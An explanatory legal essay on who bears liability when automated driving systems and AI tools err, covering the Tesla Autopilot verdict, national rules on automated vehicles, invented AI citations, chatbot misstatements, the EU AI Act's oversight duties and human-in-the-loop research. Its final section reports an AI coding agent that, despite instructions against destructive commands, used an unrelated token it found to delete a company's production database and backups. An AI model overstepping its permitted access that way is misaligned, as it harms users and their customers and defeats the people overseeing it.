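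Comparative fault is the rule for dividing damages when more than one person is responsible. The jury sets the total loss, D, and gives each responsible party a share, s, and each party then owes

payment = s × D

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The total loss was therefore about $129 million.

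| | Share of responsibility | Compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million |
| McGee | 67% | About $86.5 million | None |

Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, so the jury did not divide them. They bring Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, under which an injured person could collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer. Tesla therefore does not have to cover McGee's share. If a driver in his position has little money or insurance, the victims may never collect most of what a jury found he owes them. This problem is less obvious in *Benavides* because the punitive award was so large. Without it, the verdict would have required Tesla to pay only a third of the victims' loss.

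Comparative fault can reduce a driver's share of responsibility for a loss without lowering the standard of care the driver must meet. McGee had to watch the road as closely as the driver of a car without Autopilot, and he broke that duty completely. He was responsible for only 67% of the loss because the jury found that somebody else was responsible too.

Third-party victims may have a better chance against the producer than drivers do. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such trial with an injured third party. As third parties, Benavides and Angulo could not be blamed for failing to read the manual.

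### The challenge to the verdict

On 29 August 2025 Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that Florida law did not allow punitive damages in this case. If they were allowed, it argued, Florida law capped them at about $128 million, three times the compensation awarded against Tesla itself, and the US Constitution limited them to the amount of that compensation. Tesla also wanted the total loss reduced to $69 million, which would lower its one-third share to about $23 million.

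In a decision made public on 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside and said the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in July, and no decision had emerged by early December.

The chamber and three other business groups support Tesla. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they identify three missing features that the claimants called defects:

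- geofencing, which would have kept Autopilot off that road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The groups argue that none of these was standard in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. They add that extra braking can cause crashes if the car reacts to hazards that do not exist, and that drivers need no warning that it is dangerous not to look at the road. They fear that a company that adds one safety feature will become liable for leaving out the next, and that companies will respond by adding none.

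The point about braking is a good one. On Thanksgiving Day 2022, a Tesla changed lanes and stopped abruptly on San Francisco's Bay Bridge, causing an eight-car crash that injured nine people. Its driver blamed phantom braking. But the objection does not apply to geofencing or a driver camera, and General Motors had sold a Cadillac with both since 2017. Also in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers limit such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to check drivers' attention. Tesla did not respond. These facts don't prove that either feature would have saved Benavides, but they make it hard to argue that people thought of them only in hindsight.

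### Should the driver and the producer share responsibility?

Carmakers usually say that the driver of a level 2 car is fully responsible because the driver agreed to supervise it. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, Cassandra Burke Robertson (2024) calls that view wrong both as a description of the law and as a principle. She argues mainly that partial automation weakens the supervision it relies on. In one case she describes, German police followed a Tesla for 15 minutes in December 2022 as it held a steady 110 km/h with its driver reclined and apparently asleep. Carmakers worsen the problem when they exaggerate what their systems can do, a practice known as "autonowashing".

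Robertson argues that liability should generally fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and that this is often the producer. She wants courts to treat the driver and the software as a single system when they allocate liability. She also wants the law to encourage regular software updates. When a producer overstates a car's abilities, she wants customers to sue for fraud or breach of warranty before anyone gets hurt.

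*Benavides* only partly supports her prediction that producers would have to share liability. She expected the producer to bear primary liability, perhaps reduced for the driver's fault, but the jury assigned the driver two-thirds of the responsibility. The case also shows why the easiest way to prevent harm is hard to identify. In the last five seconds, it was for McGee to look up, and a court that looks only at the final seconds will almost always blame the human. But in the three months before, it might have been for Tesla to suspend Autopilot after the fifth or tenth strikeout.

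Sharing liability can still give both parties a reason to be careful. If McGee had been watching and a defect had caused the crash anyway, he would have owed nothing and Tesla would have owed the whole loss. But nobody can predict each party's share. The jury had no formula for the 33%, and another jury might have chosen 10% or 60% on the same evidence.

Updates are cheap for the producer, but their effect is uncertain. Cummings thought the software changes in Tesla's later recall would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot before the crash. Yet US regulators opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes after it.

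Fraud claims have run into a different difficulty. They usually depend on a class action, in which many buyers sue together, because one buyer's loss is seldom worth a lawsuit. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class of Tesla buyers who said the company had misled them about self-driving. The court found no proof that they had all seen the same statement. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

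Robertson also acknowledges that harm can occur without any defect. If no one is legally responsible for the harm, shared responsibility does not help the victim, because it only divides a loss among those who are. This is uncommon at level 2, where an inattentive driver is nearly always at fault, but it becomes much more likely once the law allows the driver to stop watching.

### Permission to look away in Germany

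In 2017, Germany began allowing drivers who use an approved highly or fully automated system to, in translation, "turn away from the traffic and the control of the vehicle". Under section 1b of its Road Traffic Act, the driver must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. The driver must also take over without delay when the system requests it, or when the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

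Drivers using these systems no longer have to watch the road, but they must stay available to take over. They may read, but may not sleep or climb into the back seat. International technical rules generally require the car to give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it begins to stop by itself, which is enough time for a typical driver but not for the slowest. Drivers are also still responsible for using the system only in the right conditions.

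The second situation is harder to apply, because the law allows the driver not to watch but still expects them to notice when something has gone wrong. A driver should surely react to a burst tyre or to other motorists sounding their horns. It is less clear whether the driver should notice the first flakes of snow. The more a court considers obvious, the closer the driver's duty comes to the level 2 duty that people find so hard to perform.

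Suppose an approved level 3 car, like Uber's software, did not recognise a pedestrian until 1.2 seconds before impact. A driver who was reading would have received no timely request to take over and had no obvious reason to look up. The driver's conduct would be lawful, although Vasquez was convicted of a crime for similar conduct. The difference is that a regulator has approved the level 3 system. Without that approval, a driver cannot lower the duty just by deciding that the car seems reliable.

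Under the German statute, the person who switches the system on is still the driver. The statute also requires the car to record when control passes between the human and the system, and when the system signals the human to take over. That record can help clear a driver who was entitled to look away, or show that a driver ignored the signal.

In 2021 Germany added rules for driverless level 4 vehicles in approved areas. A "technical supervisor", who may be far away, must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it constantly. The keeper, meaning the person or firm that runs the vehicle for its own benefit and bears its costs, must have it checked before each working day and inspected thoroughly every 90 days. The duty to monitor has therefore shrunk, while the duties to test and maintain have grown and become much more specific.

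### The British "user-in-charge"

Parliament took a different approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, whose main scheme applies in Great Britain. The government may authorise a car that can drive itself while a person sits ready at the controls. That person, the "user-in-charge", generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. If it speeds or runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company responsible for the authorised vehicle, which may be fined or lose its authorisation. The Act requires safety principles aimed at making such cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

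The immunity has limits. A user-in-charge must be fit and qualified to drive, so a drunk person cannot rely on the car to take them home. The user-in-charge also remains responsible for matters unrelated to steering and braking, such as insurance, the car's condition and children's seat belts. When the car issues a "transition demand", the user-in-charge has a set period to take control. The immunity ends when that period does, and anyone who has ignored the demand can then be prosecuted as a driver.

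British users have a clearer rule than German drivers because they do not have to look for obvious circumstances in which the system should have alerted them but did not. The Law Commissions, which designed the scheme, did not want people to have to monitor a machine they had been told they need not watch. The drawback is that nobody acts as a backup if the car fails to detect that it needs one.

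The Act's immunity does not yet protect private drivers. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, after smaller pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. A British driver with a level 2 system has the same duty to watch the road as McGee had.

### Who pays when the driver did nothing wrong?

A pedestrian hit by a level 3 car in Germany does not need to prove that the driver was careless. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is strictly liable when the operation of a vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary external event. A software failure does not qualify because it comes from the vehicle. The keeper must carry insurance, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer.

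The driver is liable too, but can avoid liability by showing that he or she was not at fault. Often the driver is also the keeper, and may then owe full compensation as keeper even when not liable as driver. Because the keeper's liability is separate, German law can reduce the driver's duty to watch without reducing the victim's compensation. When Germany allowed drivers to look away, it also doubled the maximum payable for accidents caused by automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage.

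Austria reaches a similar result with a stricter duty for drivers. Its rules allow a driver to hand certain tasks to approved systems, but the driver remains responsible for taking them back. The University of Graz explains that if an AI-steered car causes an accident, the vehicle's owner is liable under the law on road and railway accidents. The law itself names the keeper, who is usually the owner. The keeper's best defence is that the accident was unavoidable, but this defence is not available if the accident resulted from a defect in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment, which includes a software error.

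Great Britain had no such rule, since someone injured by an ordinary car there must prove that a driver was negligent. If the law had simply excused the driver, the victim would have had to sue a producer. Parliament prevented this in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer directly liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the producer. The law has been in force since 2021 but covers only vehicles officially recognised as able to drive themselves, so it will have little effect until the scheme for authorising them starts.

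The British rule also covers injuries to the person behind the wheel. Suppose the level 3 car swerves into a wall and injures that person, who was lawfully reading. In Germany, the keeper's strict liability does not extend to anyone operating the vehicle, so the driver must rely on product liability or accident insurance. In Britain, the insurer must compensate the user-in-charge unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was inappropriate.

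| | Who pays an injured pedestrian if the software fails and the driver was careful? | What must the pedestrian prove? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The keeper, through the insurer | That the vehicle's operation caused the injury |
| Austria | The keeper, through the insurer | That the vehicle's operation caused the injury |
| Great Britain | The insurer directly | That the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself |
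| Arizona | Possibly nobody | That someone was negligent or a product was defective |

In all four places a pedestrian who was partly to blame may receive less.

### Arizona without a strict rule

When Herzberg was killed in Arizona, the state did not require a car's keeper or insurer to pay for injuries regardless of fault. Its statutes required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbade them to watch video at the wheel. An injured pedestrian could sue a driver who broke those rules. But the car's owner was not liable merely for owning it, and the insurer generally paid only if the person it insured was liable.

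Suppose a crash like the one in Tempe causes a loss of $10 million, and a jury finds the pedestrian 20% at fault for crossing in the wrong place, the safety driver 30% and the company 50%. These figures are invented. Arizona reduces the award by the pedestrian's share and normally makes each defendant pay only its own share. But an employer is also liable for its employee's share, so the company would pay $8 million.

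Suppose that the state has approved the car and allows the person inside to read, that the company tested it thoroughly, and that the software meets every test for a sound design, but the car still fails to recognise the pedestrian. The safety driver's 30% and the company's 50% would both fall to zero, and the family would lose the $8 million. They would receive nothing even if the pedestrian had been crossing correctly. In Germany, the family could still claim against the car's keeper, up to the statutory limit, even if the driver's duty were reduced in the same way.

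Arizona's gap may be narrower in practice. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, both develops the software and operates the service, so an injured person can sue one wealthy company without having to separate the user's responsibility from the producer's. Waymo may also settle claims it could win, to protect its reputation. But a private owner of a level 3 car might carry only the state's minimum insurance of $25,000 for one person's injuries, and even that policy pays nothing if the owner was allowed to look away and did nothing else wrong.

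## Where has the law kept the duty to check, and can people meet it?

German law lets drivers look away from the road while an automated system is driving. Lawyers must still check what AI writes for them, and judges regularly punish those who don't. Courts have also held companies responsible for what their AI tells the public. The EU has gone further by requiring human oversight in a statute, although the duties do not apply yet.

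### Lawyers who file invented citations

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and quotations. A lawyer who cites one in an American federal court filing risks breaching Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing a court paper, the lawyer certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule is decades older than chatbots and makes no exception for them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first such case to become widely known, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

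In June 2025, England's High Court held in *Ayinde v Haringey* that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even if somebody else did the research. Sanctions range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The court heard the case together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for about £90 million in which 18 of the 45 decisions cited by the claimant's side did not exist. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

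Judges can make this mistake too. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated the trial court's order over invented citations in *Payne v. State*, a criminal case. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI.

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material AI had invented. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. The count grew by about five a day between those dates.

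The total includes people without lawyers, whom judges treat more gently. Among the 50 newest entries in a May 2026 copy of the database, 28 concern people who represented themselves and 19 concern lawyers, including the Georgia prosecutor. Charlotin records financial penalties for nine of the lawyers, from $1,000 to $17,200, and for none of the self-represented people. Rule 11 covers both groups, so the difference suggests that judges expect more from lawyers who sign filings.

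Checking that a decision exists takes a few minutes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a filing cites 20 decisions and that checking them costs $300 of a lawyer's time. If any are fake, the client, the opponent and the court waste $10,000 of work between them. With a tool that invents one citation in 50, the chance of at least one fake is

1 − (1 − 1/50)²⁰ ≈ 33%

The check therefore prevents about $3,300 of harm on average, so under the Hand formula the user clearly has a duty to do it. That duty would end only if the tool invented fewer than about one citation in 660.

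Some specialised tools have fallen well short of that. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research products, which retrieve real documents before they answer. Newer versions may do better, but in late April 2026 American courts fined three lawyers who had used products from established legal publishers.

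Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, so it may require less checking if tools become reliable enough. Other rules are less flexible. UNC Law Library notes that Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in 2026 to require filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer there would still have to check the authorities, however reliable the tool was.

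People harmed by fake citations get less help from these cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, but refused to make him pay the other side's legal costs because the opposing lawyers had not spotted the invented quotations either.

### Companies that answer the public through AI

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

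Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone entitled to rely on it, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

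Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have read the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but did not identify a test or review that would have caught the error. Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision does not bind other courts, and a company that presented evidence of thorough testing might have a better defence.

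Moffatt was a customer, but the claimants in LG München I (2026), decided by the Munich Regional Court I on 28 May 2026, were strangers to the user. They were a publisher that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary. In January, a Google search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI summary that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as notorious for subscription traps and frequent name changes. The summary had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. Its first listed source, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publisher.

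The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google relied on an argument much like the one for shrinking duties. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held that search engines need not check in advance whether the pages they find are lawful. The court reasoned that such a duty would be almost impossible to perform and would threaten the existence of search engines, which people need in order to use the internet. A search company therefore had to act only after someone told it about an obvious violation.

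The Munich court refused to apply this rule to AI summaries. Google can compare a summary with the web pages behind it, using automated means if necessary, without contacting the pages' authors. It had not done so even after the publishers complained. The court added that people can use the internet well without AI summaries.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links for themselves. The court gave several reasons for rejecting this:

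- The summary contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- A person who makes a false statement remains liable even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page.
- The summary made sense on its own and carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it.
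- If readers had to check every link, the summary would save them little work.

The court treated the summary as Google's own statement. It reasoned that the publishers might otherwise have had no remedy for a false claim that was not obviously unlawful, because they could not sue the websites for something they had never published. It ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

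This injunction did not require proof of fault. If the publishers sued for damages, they would ordinarily need to show that Google had acted intentionally or carelessly, and its failure to check after their complaints would help them show this.

The Munich ruling is preliminary, and in June Google was set to appeal (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). Google has continued to argue that people can "dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI summary could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the summary in that case was not false (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, 2026).

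No workforce could read Google's search summaries before users see them. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of them and estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That estimate is too high because it counts a summary for every search, but even a hundredth of that number would overwhelm human reviewers. Google will have to rely mainly on automated checks and on responding to complaints.

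### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

Article 14 requires producers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A more autonomous system may therefore need stronger oversight, so the duty may grow with autonomy rather than shrink. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias.

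Article 26 applies to users. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must:

- follow the producer's instructions
- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them
- suspend use and inform the producer and the authorities if they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions

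The user's duty to monitor depends on the producer's instructions, so a producer that asks for little monitoring may leave the user with little to do. But a firm cannot escape the rules just by adding a human reviewer. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

None of these duties applies yet. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

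| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a change |

The exemption for older systems is broad because it covers later copies of the same model. If a producer first sells a diagnostic program in July 2028, a private hospital that buys an unchanged copy in 2030 would have no duties under Article 26, though it would still owe its patients reasonable care.

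The 2026 regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Users previously had to do their best to ensure that staff working with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

A user who breaches Article 26 may have to pay a large fine, but the Act gives an injured person no claim for damages. PPC Land reports that the Munich court read the Act as allowing the publishers only to complain to the authorities. A breach might still help someone prove negligence under national law.

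### Why these duties have survived

| Output | Can a person check it cheaply? | Why is someone still responsible? | What can the injured person get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's citation | Yes | The lawyer vouches for the filing | Sometimes legal costs |
| A company's AI answer | Yes, but not millions of them | The law treats it as the company's own statement | Damages or an injunction |
| A high-risk system's decision | Often not | A statute will require oversight | Nothing directly under the Act |

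The lawyers' cases are weak evidence against the idea that the duty to check shrinks as autonomy grows, because the tools only draft text and a human decides whether to file it. If the duty depends on what a person can usefully check, we would expect it to remain strong in these cases.

Google's summaries are a harder case because no human approves them. The Munich court treated the summary as Google's own statement, so it could hold Google responsible without deciding how much monitoring was reasonable. Victims of false statements could therefore remain protected even if a company's duty to monitor shrank.

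That solution may not extend to harm that involves no statement, such as when the plumbing firm's software floods a flat. Schneier would treat AI agents as legal agents of whoever deploys them, so the firm would be as responsible for its software's work as for a human's, but courts have not generally accepted this.

The AI Act is the clearest example of a legislature keeping a duty to monitor where people may be unable to follow what a system does. Nobody has had to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet, so there is no practical evidence of whether users can meet them.

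### The doctor who may be wrong either way

Like lawyers, doctors owe a professional duty of care, but they often cannot easily check an AI's output. If a doctor follows a program's mistaken advice, the patient can argue that a competent doctor would have used independent judgment. If the doctor overrides advice that turns out to be right, the patient can argue that the doctor ignored a warning. Htin describes the same dilemma for social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk.

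Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer studied how jurors might judge such doctors in "When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?" (2021). About 2,000 American adults each read a story in which an AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and a doctor either followed or rejected the advice. The patient suffered harm in every version.

Participants judged doctors more favourably when they gave standard care and when they followed the AI. So when the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting it was the doctor's safest choice. When it recommended an unusual dose, neither choice was as safe, because accepting it meant departing from standard care and rejecting it meant going against the AI.

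In "Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists" (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
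| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Jurors blamed the radiologist considerably more for overriding a correct warning. They did not clearly blame the radiologist less when the AI had missed the problem too. Among jurors considering the brain bleed, fewer blamed the radiologist for overriding the warning when they also learned how often the AI's warnings were false alarms. A hospital that keeps good records of an AI's errors may therefore protect its doctors in court.

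The participants read short descriptions and had no experts to explain what a competent doctor would have done, or other jurors to argue with. Bernstein's team did not test a case in which a doctor follows a false alarm and orders a harmful procedure. But the results give doctors a reason to act on any warning, even one they believe is wrong.

Suppose a program flags 40 scans on which a doctor sees nothing wrong, and 10 of them do show a tumour. If she overrides the program and misses one of those tumours, she risks a lawsuit in which its warning counts against her. Sending all 40 patients for tests is safer for her, although 30 do not need them. She therefore has a strong incentive to follow the program, despite her duty to use her own judgment.

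### When the human takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. She argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Critics have applied the idea to Uber's safety driver.

One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised pilots put the plane into a stall and did not recover. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish stressed that automation had shaped those mistakes by leaving pilots with little practice at flying manually and then handing them control in an emergency.

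The criticism does not excuse every operator. Al-Haroun's solicitor could have found the fake citations by looking them up. The safety driver in Tempe is a mixed case, because she broke a rule she could have followed, but her employer gave her little support. The doctor who cannot see a tumour is the clearest example of a crumple zone, since more effort would not help her see it.

Htin concludes that a regulator who requires people to do a task they cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. Ben Green made a related argument in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that most relied on people to do things that research suggests they cannot do well, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He argued that such policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms,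 because the promise of a human check reassures the public. When something goes wrong, the frontline worker may take the blame instead of the agency that chose the algorithm.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in "Humans in the Loop" (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what role that person should play. They identified nine possible roles, five of which are especially relevant to the duty to monitor. Each of the five requires different support.

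| Role | Purpose | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch and fix mistakes | Time, and relevant knowledge the system lacks |
| Resilience | Keep things safe when the system fails | A way to stop it, and regular practice |
| Friction | Slow down decisions | Authority to delay them |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Access to the reasons behind it |
| Accountability | Give people someone to hold responsible | Real control, or the person is only a scapegoat |

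Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that someone can succeed in one role and fail in another, though they do not reject human oversight. A worker with a stop button may be able to shut down a machine that catches fire but still be unable to spot a subtle bias in its decisions. Htin gives an example of useful friction, in which a judge must write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a program's risk score. The judge then has an independent view to compare with the score.

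Article 14 gives the same people the tasks of monitoring, interpreting, overriding and stopping a system, so it combines several of these roles. But it also requires producers to make those tasks possible, and Article 26 requires users to provide training and support. Article 14 is weaker on automation bias, because making people aware of the bias may achieve little. Neither training nor instructions prevented it in the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between producers and users, and doubt that authorities can easily enforce a duty to enable awareness.

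### Can a demanding duty lead to better systems?

Defenders of strict duties reply that firms will not build systems people can oversee unless the law gives them a reason to. If courts excused every user who could not understand a system, a firm could reduce its liability by buying the system that is hardest to understand. Htin would therefore hold a user negligent for assigning a person to supervise a high-risk system without designing the job around human limits. He would also expect the producer to show that people can oversee the system.

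Some signs suggest that legal pressure works. After the publishers complained, later versions of Google's summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context. Google attributed the change to a revision of its machine learning, so the complaint may not have caused it. The citation cases have encouraged people to build automated checks, and Charlotin offers a program that looks for invented references.

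The number of citation cases roughly tripled in less than ten months, despite the fines. Wider use of AI and better detection probably explain some of that growth. The growth also shows a limit of the argument, since a lawyer can check a citation but cannot redesign the tool that invented it. The duty is more likely to improve a system if it falls on someone who can change the system, refuse to buy it or limit its use. A hospital can do some of these things, but an individual radiologist usually cannot.

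Green proposes making institutions justify oversight before they rely on it. A government agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency promises. The public or its representatives would review the agency's case before it could use the algorithm.

A hospital could gather similar evidence by adding scans with known errors to the program's output and counting how many its doctors catch. If they caught 18 out of 20, the hospital could reasonably rely on their review for errors of that type. If they caught only two, it would learn before any patient was harmed that it needed a different safeguard, and it would have little basis for blaming a doctor who later missed such an error.

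## What must the user of an AI agent check?

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

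The agent was Cursor, a commercial programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When some login details did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token (a kind of password for programs) to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

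PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses. But Railway did not limit what each token could do, so this one could also delete live data. Railway's system did not require confirmation before deleting data. It also stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the agent deleted those too.

PocketOS had taken some care. It had paid for a leading model, kept the agent's task in the staging environment and written project rules to restrain it. Cursor had also instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. But PocketOS had not found out what its token could do, and its newest usable backup was three months old. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane complains that the warning was buried.

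The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that a chatbot's account of its own behaviour can be unreliable.

The rental firms suffered first, on Saturday morning, when customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later restored the data from off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, so the lasting harm was probably much smaller than it had seemed.

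### Precautions before and during the run

Most of the precautions that could have helped PocketOS were available only before the agent started.

| Precaution | When | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Keep unneeded credentials out of the agent's reach | Before | The agent would not have found the token |
| Limit each token to one job | Before | The token could not have deleted data |
| Store a recent backup somewhere else | Before | The firms would have lost hours of data instead of months |
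| Make the host require human approval for deletions | Before | The deletion would have waited for a person |
| Set a spending limit | Before | None, but it caps the loss when an agent can make payments |
| Tell the agent in writing not to delete things | Before | PocketOS and Cursor did this, and it failed |
| Watch the agent and stop it | During | Someone might have noticed the search for a token, but not stopped a nine-second deletion |

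PocketOS could have removed the token and kept a separate backup without Railway's help. Railway offered no way to limit what the token could do, so PocketOS would have had to keep it away from the agent or use another host. Crane argues that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems the agent connects to must enforce the limits. He wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. That works only if the person reads the request, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through.

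The Hand formula also favours the early precautions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company gives its agent 1,000 tasks a year, one task in 20,000 ends in a destructive mistake, and each mistake costs other people $200,000. The expected harm is $10,000 a year.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A person watches every task, at $20 each | $20,000 | $10,000 at most |
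| Separate nightly backup, which avoids 90% of the loss | $600 | $9,000 |
| Removing stray credentials, which avoids 80% of what remains | $500 | $800 |

In this example, the company has no duty to monitor the agent task by task, even if its staff never lose concentration. It does have a duty to check the agent's surroundings, which here means keeping the backup and removing the credentials. Those two steps are cheap and leave only $200 of expected harm a year, so neglecting them would be hard to excuse.

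### When an agent injures a stranger

The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, but the customers who came to collect cars did not. A traveller who had to pay more for another car that Saturday would probably have no negligence claim against PocketOS, however careless it had been. Courts in England and the United States generally do not award negligence damages to a stranger who has lost only money.

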